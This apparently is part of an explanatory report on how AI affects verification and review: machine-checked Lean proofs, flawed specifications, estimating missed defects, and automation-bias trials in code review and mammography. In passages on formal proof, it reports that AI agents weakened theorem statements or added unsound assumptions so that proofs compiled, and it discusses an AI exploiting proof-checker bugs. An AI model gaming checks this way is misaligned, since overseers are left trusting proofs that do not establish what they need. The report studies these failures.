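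The false-alarm formula also gives the reading time per fixed flaw if we replace the share of reports that are real with the share fixed. At half an hour of reading per report, maintainers would have spent almost 6 hours per fixed flaw by VulnCheck's count and about 4 hours by Anthropic's November figures, not including time spent writing patches. These times will fall as maintainers work through the backlog, but they are still well above the 33 minutes calculated from the share of findings that proved real.

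AI may not be the main reason so many reports remain open. Lbath and colleagues compared programs that report flaws in different ways, including OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, which used automated testing to find errors before language models could.

| Program | How reports reach the people who fix them | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, 2021 | Built into the project's own workflow | 71% within 90 days |
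| Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent | Selected reports to outside maintainers | 94% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | Bulk reports to outside maintainers | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | Bulk reports to outside maintainers | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk reports to outside maintainers | 5% |

Maintainers were already leaving most bulk vulnerability reports open long before AI wrote any. The flaws in Anthropic's reports were fixed more often when a security firm had reviewed the reports first, but the review may not be the cause. The two groups may differ in how serious the flaws were and how much time maintainers had to fix them.

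Companies that search their own code can assign people to fix what they find. Lbath and colleagues describe three vendors that shipped fixes for their own code at many times their earlier rate. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected the number of its new patches to keep growing for some time. The number of fixes can therefore grow quickly when the same company finds and fixes the flaws. We can't tell from these reports how many known flaws those companies have yet to fix, because only the fixed ones become public.

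The usual measure of repair speed, the median time to a fix, can also hide a growing backlog because it covers only flaws that vendors have fixed. The Zero Day Initiative passes vulnerability reports to software vendors and publishes the dates of each report and fix. In a sample of its cases, the median stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Suppose a vendor receives ten reports a month and fixes each flaw in about 100 days. If reports rise to 50 a month and the vendor still fixes only ten of them, at the same speed, the median stays at about 100 days while the backlog grows by 40 flaws a month. To detect this, researchers would have to track every report from the day it arrives and count those still open after, say, 90 days.

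## Machine-checked proofs and what people still have to check

In formal verification, a computer can check an AI's proof that a program meets its specification, so nobody has to read the proof. People still have to check that the specification correctly describes what the program should do. Code review and security auditing have no equivalent automatic check, so a person usually has to judge whether each comment or report is right.

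### How a computer checks a proof

The specification is a precise logical statement of what the program must do. People or AI systems write the proof in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, by the definition of "even".
2. *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n*, by substitution.
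3. 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), by the distributive law.
4. *a* + *b* is twice a whole number, so it is even, by the definition again.

The kernel compares each step with the rule it cites. If step 3 ended in 2(*m* + *n* + 1), no rule would allow it and the kernel would reject the proof. A proof about software works the same way, but its rules also describe what each instruction does, and it can run to more than a million lines.

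People and AI systems usually write a shorter script, which other software expands into these steps. Mistakes in that software don't make a false proof acceptable, because the kernel checks its output. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes this part of Lean as "untrusted by design". An AI that writes the script needs no more trust than this software does. If the AI fails 49 times and succeeds on the 50th attempt, the failures use computing time, but no reviewer has to look at them.

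Formal proof is the clearest case for a real speed-up from AI. A code reviewer who checks less is more likely to miss errors, but a proof engineer can stop reading proofs without letting an invalid one through, as long as the kernel that checks them is sound.

### The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.

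| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts had already vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement |
| Is every step valid? | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

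Only the first question calls for mathematical judgement, and experts had answered it before the proof existed. The definition takes up two lines.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one proof checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours, or 24 working years, to read it. If 50 people each spent a full eight-hour day on the certification, they spent 400 hours in total, less than 1% of that reading time.

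But nobody would have read 17 million lines, so the comparison exaggerates the saving. Earlier formal proofs are a better baseline. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorems differ, and the 11 days are elapsed time for a large computing effort, but those differences are far too small to explain the whole gap.

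Line count is a poor measure of the work in a proof. The Kepler proof has about 500,000 lines and the Fermat proof 13 million. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all six kernels accepted it the next day in a five-hour run.

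People still had to do some of the checking. Two checkers bundled with Lean could not process the original proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, and a third reached its step limit on five files. Sutherland had to establish that neither failure meant an error in the proof, then use a newer version or raise the limit.

Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's explanatory draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. The theorem is nevertheless settled, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on anyone's explanation of it.

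### A sorting program that returns nothing

The kernel checks that a program meets its specification, even if the specification is a bad one. Suppose an engineer wants a sorting program and writes:

for all positions *i* < *j*, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*]

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. An AI then submits a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, along with a proof that the program meets the specification. A list violates the specification only if a larger item comes before a smaller one. An empty list has no items, so the proof checker's kernel correctly accepts the proof.

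The engineer forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. The obvious repairs can fail too, as the input [3, 1, 3] shows:

| What the specification requires | A program that meets it | Output for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Returns an empty list | [ ] |
| Ascending order and the same length | Returns only zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| Ascending order and the same set of values | Drops repeated items | [1, 3] |
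| Ascending order and each value as often as in the input | Has to sort | [1, 3, 3] |

The last version adds a second condition:

for every value *x*, count(*x*, output) = count(*x*, input)

The empty list now fails, because 3 appears twice in the input and never in the output. Even this specification may leave something out. A hospital that sorts patients by urgency may want equally urgent patients to stay in order of arrival, and neither condition requires that.

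A specification that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is impossible to satisfy. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so any attempt to prove it will fail and somebody will look for the mistake. The faulty sorting specification gives no such warning because it is easier to prove than the correct one.

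Errors of this kind occur in real code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct against its specifications. In one program, a procedure for deriving encryption keys had values in the wrong order but passed every proof. Catching such defects requires checks that are weaker than proof, such as comparing outputs with known answers, connecting to other implementations, or having people review the specification.

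AI agents can make the problem worse, because they work towards a proof that compiles. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), agents tended to weaken what they had to prove or add unsound assumptions when that helped the proof compile. People had to audit the theorem statements and definitions by hand.

The time such an audit takes depends on the length of the statement and of everything it refers to. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis needed only definitions already in Mathlib. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions outside Mathlib. An expert reading one line a minute would need about 93 hours to read them. As of mid-November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

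Readers also have to compare the formal theorem with the paper's claim. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

A machine-checked proof may not follow the written argument, even when both prove the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not follow OpenAI's written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the formal theorem, but a mathematician who borrows a step from the written proof may be relying on something that no computer has checked.

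### Assumptions and faulty checkers

Every proof relies on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so an author cannot easily hide an extra one. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Software proofs also depend on a description of the machine that runs the program, and that description can be wrong. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified a small operating system against a widely used formal model of RISC-V processors. They found 11 bugs in the operating system and one in the model.

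Their main theorem, whose proof runs to 1.6 million lines, also has a gap much like the one in the sorting example. It restricts the system to legal outputs but doesn't require it to produce any, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. Running the system and typing a command takes seconds and, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out, lets anyone rule this out.

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and an unrelated bug led a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, to accept it too. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example, and nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug.

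A second checker protects well against accidents. If each of two checkers would wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their bugs are unrelated, both would accept about one in a million. But that calculation doesn't apply when an author searches for a proof that exploits bugs in both checkers, as the Collatz proof did.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) questions whether independent checkers are useful at all, since its author knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. De Moura partly answered this two days later, reporting that an OpenAI researcher had used a security-focused AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught every one the AI found.

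Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. Under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it cannot accept a false theorem. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) attributes most of the remaining risk to the software that translates con-leche into machine code and runs it. Breitner also produced a version in another programming language because the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

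The danger of an AI quietly exploiting a kernel bug seems small so far. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). More powerful models could change that, but running several current checkers takes little effort compared with reading the proof.

### AI-written proofs for real software

The usual baseline for verification by hand is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to a proof checker's kernel). seL4's developers reported in 2009 that verifying about 8,700 lines of C had taken about 20 person-years. About 11 went into the proof itself and the rest into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

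Kaashoek and Zeldovich's system, xv6, is the closest recent comparison. They verified its 6,657 lines of code with Claude Code in 102 days, including the time to build their framework. If both worked on it every day, that is 204 person-days, or a little under one working year. On that rough count, verifying xv6 took less than a tenth of the effort of the seL4 proof itself.

AI may not account for all of the difference between the two projects. The seL4 team had to develop methods that barely existed, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich built on later proof techniques and an existing processor model. The two proofs also establish different properties. The AI also didn't work alone. The two researchers typed instructions totaling about three times the length of their paper.

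Comparing two proofs within one compiler removes some of these differences. Experts had spent several months proving that one of the compiler's transformations preserves a program's meaning. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026), Claude Code proved the same for a related transformation in about 96 hours from start to finish. One of the experts had earlier tried to write this second proof by hand and set it aside. But the two tasks differed, because the experts had to invent the technique, whereas Claude had their finished proof as a template.

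Larger projects have followed. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports that AI agents, guided by one researcher, wrote and verified an engine that compiles programs as they run. The first version took about ten working days and the whole project four weeks. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one researcher spent five weeks directing agents' work on a chain of verified components, from application code down to a processor design. Nobody reviewed the proofs, and the researcher focused on statements, designs and decisions.

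These reports show that one or two experts can now finish work that used to need a team. They are much weaker evidence for any particular speed-up, because nobody did the same project without AI and people rarely publish attempts they abandoned.

In two 2026 papers, people had to check that formal statements matched the program or paper they described. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* covers a program that reclaims unused memory. The earlier proof assumed that older data never points to newer data, which fails once programs can modify their data. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was useful for repairing the proof once people had judged candidate replacements for that assumption against what the program does. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, agents formalized one proof written by people and one written by AI. The computing costs were similar, but the AI-written proof needed more rounds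 of human review to match the formal statements to the paper.

Some published savings are calculated without timing anyone. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a 71.1% reduction in human effort. The researchers gave the AI the opening lines of proofs that experts had already finished and asked it to complete the rest. The figure measures lines saved, but a proof engineer may spend a day finding the right opening and ten minutes writing the remaining lines. The method also assumes the engineer starts in the right direction.

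*SpecAgent* (2026) compares its tool's average of 28 minutes per program with the five months people spent specifying and verifying software that reads digital certificates. The comparison is between average computing time and the calendar time of a single project, and it leaves out the time people would need to check the specifications the tool writes.

### The one small trial

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no randomized study that timed engineers proving software correct with and without AI. The closest is a small mathematics trial, *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026). Seven people with some experience of Lean each translated six written proofs into it, three with AI tools and three without. They were randomly assigned to use the tools in either the first week or the second.

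With AI, the probability of getting both the statement and the proof right rose by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 50. Attempts took an estimated 7 minutes longer with AI, but the interval ran from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer. An attempt took about two hours on average, so the data are consistent with anything from a time saving of over a third to a slowdown of nearly half.

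The trial took place between May and August 2025, before agents that can write whole proofs became common. Participants mostly wrote the formal proofs themselves and used AI for suggestions or to search Mathlib. In the condition without AI, they also lost that search tool, which one participant missed most.

In the 2026 software projects, people wrote few or none of the proofs, so timing only proof writing in a new trial would miss most of their work. The trial would have to measure how long people take to write and check the specification, and then have independent experts look for missing requirements.

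## How to count the errors that slip through, and what has been found

People who look for missing requirements, check code or assess safety claims will overlook some errors, so researchers have to estimate how many remain. They can plant defects, compare two reviewers' findings, wait for failures or re-audit a sample. AI assistance can bias any of these estimates.

### Planting defects

Suppose researchers plant 20 defects in a program, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. The reviewers found 75% of the planted defects. If they are equally good at finding real ones, the 30 they found are 75% of the total:

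30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 real defects, of which they missed 10

With only 20 planted defects, the estimate is rough. The 95% interval around 75% runs from about 53% to 89%, so the reviewers may have missed anywhere from 4 to 26 real defects. Somebody also has to remove every planted defect before release.

The method assumes that planted and real defects are equally hard to find. Planted ones are often small slips, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, because those are easy to write. A missing requirement is harder to plant and usually harder to notice. If the 30 real defects the reviewers found were only half of the total, they missed another 30.

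AI can make this problem worse if it is better at spotting small slips than design flaws. Suppose reviewers with AI find 19 of the 20 planted defects but still only 30 real ones. The estimated number of missed defects falls from 10 to fewer than 2, even though the reviewers missed as many real defects as before.

### Comparing two reviewers

Researchers can avoid planting anything by having two people review the same code separately. Suppose the first finds 24 defects, the second finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 16 of the first reviewer's 24, or two thirds. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all defects, the total is:

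24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30

Together they found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 different defects, so about two remain undetected. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The calculation works only if finding a defect is no more likely for one reviewer when the other has found it. Two reviewers who start from the same AI review break this condition, because their comments overlap more, as they did in the 2024 experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Here is what happens if the overlap rises to 19 and the code really contains 30 defects:

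| | Independent reviewers | Reviewers with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first | 24 | 24 |
| Found by the second | 20 | 20 |
| Found by both | 16 | 19 |
| Different defects found | 28 | 25 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 25.3 |
| Estimated to be unseen | 2 | 0.3 |
| Actually unseen | 2 | 5 |

The pair with shared blind spots misses more defects, but its estimated number of missed defects is close to zero. A manager who relied on that estimate would conclude that AI had made the reviews more thorough.

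The estimate can be too low without AI as well, because some defects are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a program has 20 easy defects that each reviewer finds 90% of the time and 20 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 20 defects, and about 16 are on both lists. The estimated total is about 24, though the true total is 40. The estimate can also be too high when reviewers specialise. If one concentrates on the database and the other on the user interface, they may still find 20 defects each but share only 8, which gives an estimate of 50.

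Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after both reviewers have searched, which removes the overlap in their findings that the AI causes. Using the AI as the second reviewer is cheaper, but the person and the AI may still tend to miss the same hard defects, or each may be better at finding a different kind.

### Waiting for failures and re-auditing a sample

Follow-up means counting the failures that appear after release. It needs no planted defects and measures the harm that people care about. But some defects take years to cause a failure, and others never do. Suppose that within a year, users run into 6 of the 10 defects missed in the first example. The reviewers would appear to have caught 30 of 36 defects, or 83%, when they actually caught 75%.

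Both groups also need the same follow-up time and similar use. If a company adopted AI six months ago, its AI-assisted releases have had less time to fail than its older ones. A revert rate, such as the flat one described in "When review becomes the bottleneck in software firms", includes only problems that somebody has noticed.

A blind re-audit, in which an expert rechecks a random sample of finished work without knowing what the first reviewer found or whether AI was involved, gives an answer sooner. If the expert re-audits 50 of 1,000 approved changes and finds 6 defects, the whole set should contain about 120. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 44 to 261, because the estimate is based on only six defects.

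The auditor will miss some defects too, and you can estimate how many by planting a few. If the auditor finds 80% of the planted defects, the estimate rises from 120 to 150. An auditor who uses the same AI as the original reviewers may share their blind spots, which would make both groups look better than they are.

### How many defects a trial needs

Suppose reviewers miss 10% of defects without AI, and researchers want to know whether AI raises this to 15%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of defects they need in each group is approximately:

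(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)²

= 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 682

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives about 685 defects per group. Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 200 per group, and detecting a rise to 12.5% about 2,500.

These figures are counts of known defects. With four defects per program, reaching 685 takes about 170 reviews in each group, compared with 24 in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Even 170 is optimistic, because a tired reviewer may miss several defects in the same program. If misses within a review have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs 30% more reviews, or about 220.

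A trial with a few dozen reviews can detect only very large changes in the share of missed defects. If such a trial finds no significant difference, AI may still have raised the miss rate by 50%.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even a large trial can mismeasure error rates if the researchers are mistaken about which programs contain defects. Suppose an answer key lists 100 programs as correct, but 8 of them have a bug. A reviewer rejects those 8 and 4 of the other 92. Scored against the key, the reviewer's false alarm rate is 12%. The true rate is 4 out of 92, or about 4%.

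*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) found this problem when repeating Jin and Chen's study of AI code reviewers. Jin and Chen had reported that models rejected many more correct programs when asked to explain their verdict and propose a fix than when asked only for a yes or no. Farrag gave six newer models the same short Python programs and Java versions of some of them.

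One of the three sets of programs came with test code that defined its checks but never called them, so every program that loaded passed, including all 533 entries labelled correct and 252 labelled buggy. Once Farrag made the checks run, 507 of the 533 passed and none of the 252 did. The 533 entries also contained only 91 different correct programs, so one wrong label could count about six times.

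Farrag removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests, then checked disputed cases against the written requirements. In the second step, Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed the first. Many of the Java programs failed on very large or negative numbers. A model had correctly named the defect in 29 of the 39 defective programs that Farrag found by reviewing the models' rejections, but those answers had been scored as mistakes because the answer key was wrong.

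| Share of correct programs rejected | After the first audit | After correcting the disputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 16.0% | 5.9% |
| Increase, same programs and models | 5.4 points | 2.2 points |

Asking for more still produces more false alarms, but the increase is less than half as large as first reported. The corrected rates may be somewhat too favourable to the models, because Farrag looked hardest at programs that a model had rejected. This kind of search can show that an apparent false alarm was a real defect, but it is unlikely to uncover a bug that every model missed. The result also depends on what counts as a defect. If programs that fail only at a numeric limit count as correct, the two rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

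The same mistake can occur when researchers plant defects in existing code. If a reviewer reports a real bug that nobody planted, researchers may count it as a false alarm, which penalizes better reviewers more. Researchers should therefore check every unexpected report against the requirements. They should also check a random sample of the code that nobody flagged, because otherwise they will credit the unplanted bugs that reviewers found but overlook the ones that every reviewer missed.

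### Whether people can still find the errors

People who let AI write their code may later find it harder to spot mistakes in it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig tested this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) by planting defects in the code of 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand, wrote another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third.

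The researchers then made small changes that broke each program, such as reversing a condition or shifting a number by one. They made four changes in each program the participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the changes without running the code or using AI. The researchers did not mention this test in advance, so that nobody would study their code more closely than usual.

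| | Own code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted changes found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average time per change found | 37 s | 60 s | 109 s |
| Marked places that were not planted changes | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People understood code they had produced with AI less well than their own, but better than code they had never seen. The first difference is modest and uncertain. After adjusting for task and participant skill, Oertel and colleagues estimate that people needed 22% less time per change in their own code than in code they had produced with AI (95% interval about 1% to 38%).

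AI cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. After subtracting the extra 30 seconds of searching, it saved 9 minutes 40 seconds per program. But participants missed, on average, 0.34 more of the four planted changes when they had used AI. Dividing the time saved by the extra misses gives a break-even point of about 28 minutes per missed defect. If a program had only one such defect, the break-even point would be just under two hours. Neither break-even point accounts for whether AI changes the number of defects in the code to begin with.

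Memory explains part of the gap. Participants said they recognised 59% of the changes they found in code they had written by hand by remembering the original, compared with 34% in code written with AI. They searched the code in the same session they wrote it in. After a month, they might have forgotten both programs, and the advantage of writing by hand could shrink.

Participants who copied more of the AI's code into their solution, or more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each change. Ten participants admitted checking the AI's code only superficially. One said "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for their future self.

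The experiment used single-method tasks and an older chatbot, Qwen3-32B, so its results may not apply to agents that write whole projects. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Students who used a coding agent correctly answered far fewer questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 participants that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI. Samples this small can easily produce conflicting results.

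AI may also prevent people from learning the skills they need to check work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial with 52 mostly junior programmers learning Trio, a Python library that lets a program handle several tasks at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

According to Anthropic, which published the research, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can recognise that code is wrong and explain why. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

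| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it do everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked it to fix and check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked follow-up questions | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored nearly as well as those without AI and were among the fastest. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions, and each pattern of use covers only a handful of people.

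The trial measured understanding a few minutes after a first lesson, so it doesn't show how many defects these programmers would miss at work. The quiz also covered a library that was new to them, whereas an experienced auditor has already learned most of the relevant skills. The results are most worrying for teams that expect today's juniors to check AI-written code in a few years.

### Whether AI-assisted code costs more to maintain

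Code can pass review with no obvious defect and still be hard to change later. Programmers call this technical debt, because a shortcut saves time now but adds work later. Two studies that looked for this added work came to different conclusions.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied the first release of GitHub Copilot, a June 2021 preview that was open to selected users and officially supported five programming languages. They compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written in others, from a year before the preview to a year after.

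They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If rework rose by 10% in the supported languages and by 7% in the others, the estimated effect of Copilot would be about 3 percentage points. Subtracting one change from the other removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a general rise in activity.

After the preview, projects in the supported languages had 17.7% more added lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests, relative to the others. Contributors also made 2.4% more follow-up changes after submission for a given number of pull requests. The researchers treat that increase as a sign of technical debt, and its printed standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 4.4%.

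The burden seemed to fall on experienced people. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, about ten more a year each, and made 19% fewer commits of their own. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits.

Copilot may not have caused all of the 19% fall. Xu and colleagues ranked contributors by how active they had been before the preview. Contributors picked for an unusually busy or quiet year tend to move back towards their usual level the next year, with or without Copilot. Comparing busy contributors only with equally busy ones in other languages would remove this effect, but the published equations don't make clear whether the analysis did this. The rework finding doesn't have this problem, because it comes from whole projects.

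Rework is also an imperfect measure of debt. It counts problems that contributors fixed before the code was merged, and more rework could mean either worse submissions or more careful reviewers. The data did not show who used Copilot, and the 2021 preview was far weaker than current tools.

A more direct test is to ask new people to change the finished code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each new participant one of these solutions to extend without AI and without meeting its author.

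The median time in the second phase was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the code written with AI. An automated measure of code quality showed no significant difference either. In the first phase, AI had reduced the median completion time by 30.7%, so the developers who used it apparently saved time without making the next person's work much harder.

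The experiment is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a large slowdown for the next developer. Under the researchers' statistical model, the results for code by people who regularly used AI are consistent with anything from a 46% reduction in the next developer's time to a 33% increase. Only 75 of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution. If badly written code made some of the others give up, their times are missing from the comparison.

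Developers extending AI-assisted code more often added complexity to already complicated methods than those extending code written without AI (55% compared with 31%). This is a warning sign, but they also simplified such methods more often (20% compared with 9%). Four of the AI users had each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody without AI had added more than 660. A larger program usually takes more work to maintain, even if each line is as easy to change as before.

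The two results are compatible. Reviewers in Microsoft's projects may have sent back more AI-assisted code and merged it only once it was good enough. Borg and colleagues had people extend code after only one feature had been added, but maintenance problems often build up over years. Their experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common, so we can learn little from either study about the code that agents write today.

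### How wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists

Missed errors are much easier to count in radiology than in code review, because later tests usually show which patients had cancer. This has let radiologists measure how strong automation bias is.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

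| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. We can't attribute the whole gap to the suggestions without knowing how the same people would have rated those images unaided. The share of wrong suggestions was also deliberately high, at 30%. A real tool that erred less often would mislead people on fewer images, but they might trust it more on each one.

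In a smaller 2026 experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without help and then again with a commercial AI tool at least six weeks later. Of the cancers the tool failed to mark, readers caught a median of 71% without it and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that with the tool, their eyes settled on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time. The AI round always came second, which could have influenced the results, but practice would normally be expected to improve performance.

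An area the AI leaves unmarked on an image can thus be as misleading as a wrong mark. In code review, a file without AI comments can mislead in the same way.

### The MASAI trial

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial measured both how much work AI saved and how many cancers went undetected. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram.

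In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that these marks were initially hidden and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. This should have limited automation bias, although the radiologists could see the risk score from the start.

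The same radiologists worked in both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read. This kept the better readers from ending up mostly in one group.

Researchers then waited to see who developed an interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported this main result.

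| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

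AI reduced the number of readings by 44.2%. The trial didn't measure reading time, but AI probably did save time, because each reading with AI would have had to take about 80% longer to cancel out the reduction. In the 2026 eye-tracking experiment, images with four or more AI marks took 34 seconds instead of 25, or 36% longer.

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI narrowly passed the trial's non-inferiority test, which had a 20% margin. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

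Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have gone unnoticed until a later screening. Finding them early may still be valuable, and Hernström and colleagues report that most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. But the number of problems found can rise much more than the number of later failures falls, so a software team that counts only the bugs its AI reports could easily overestimate how many failures it has prevented.

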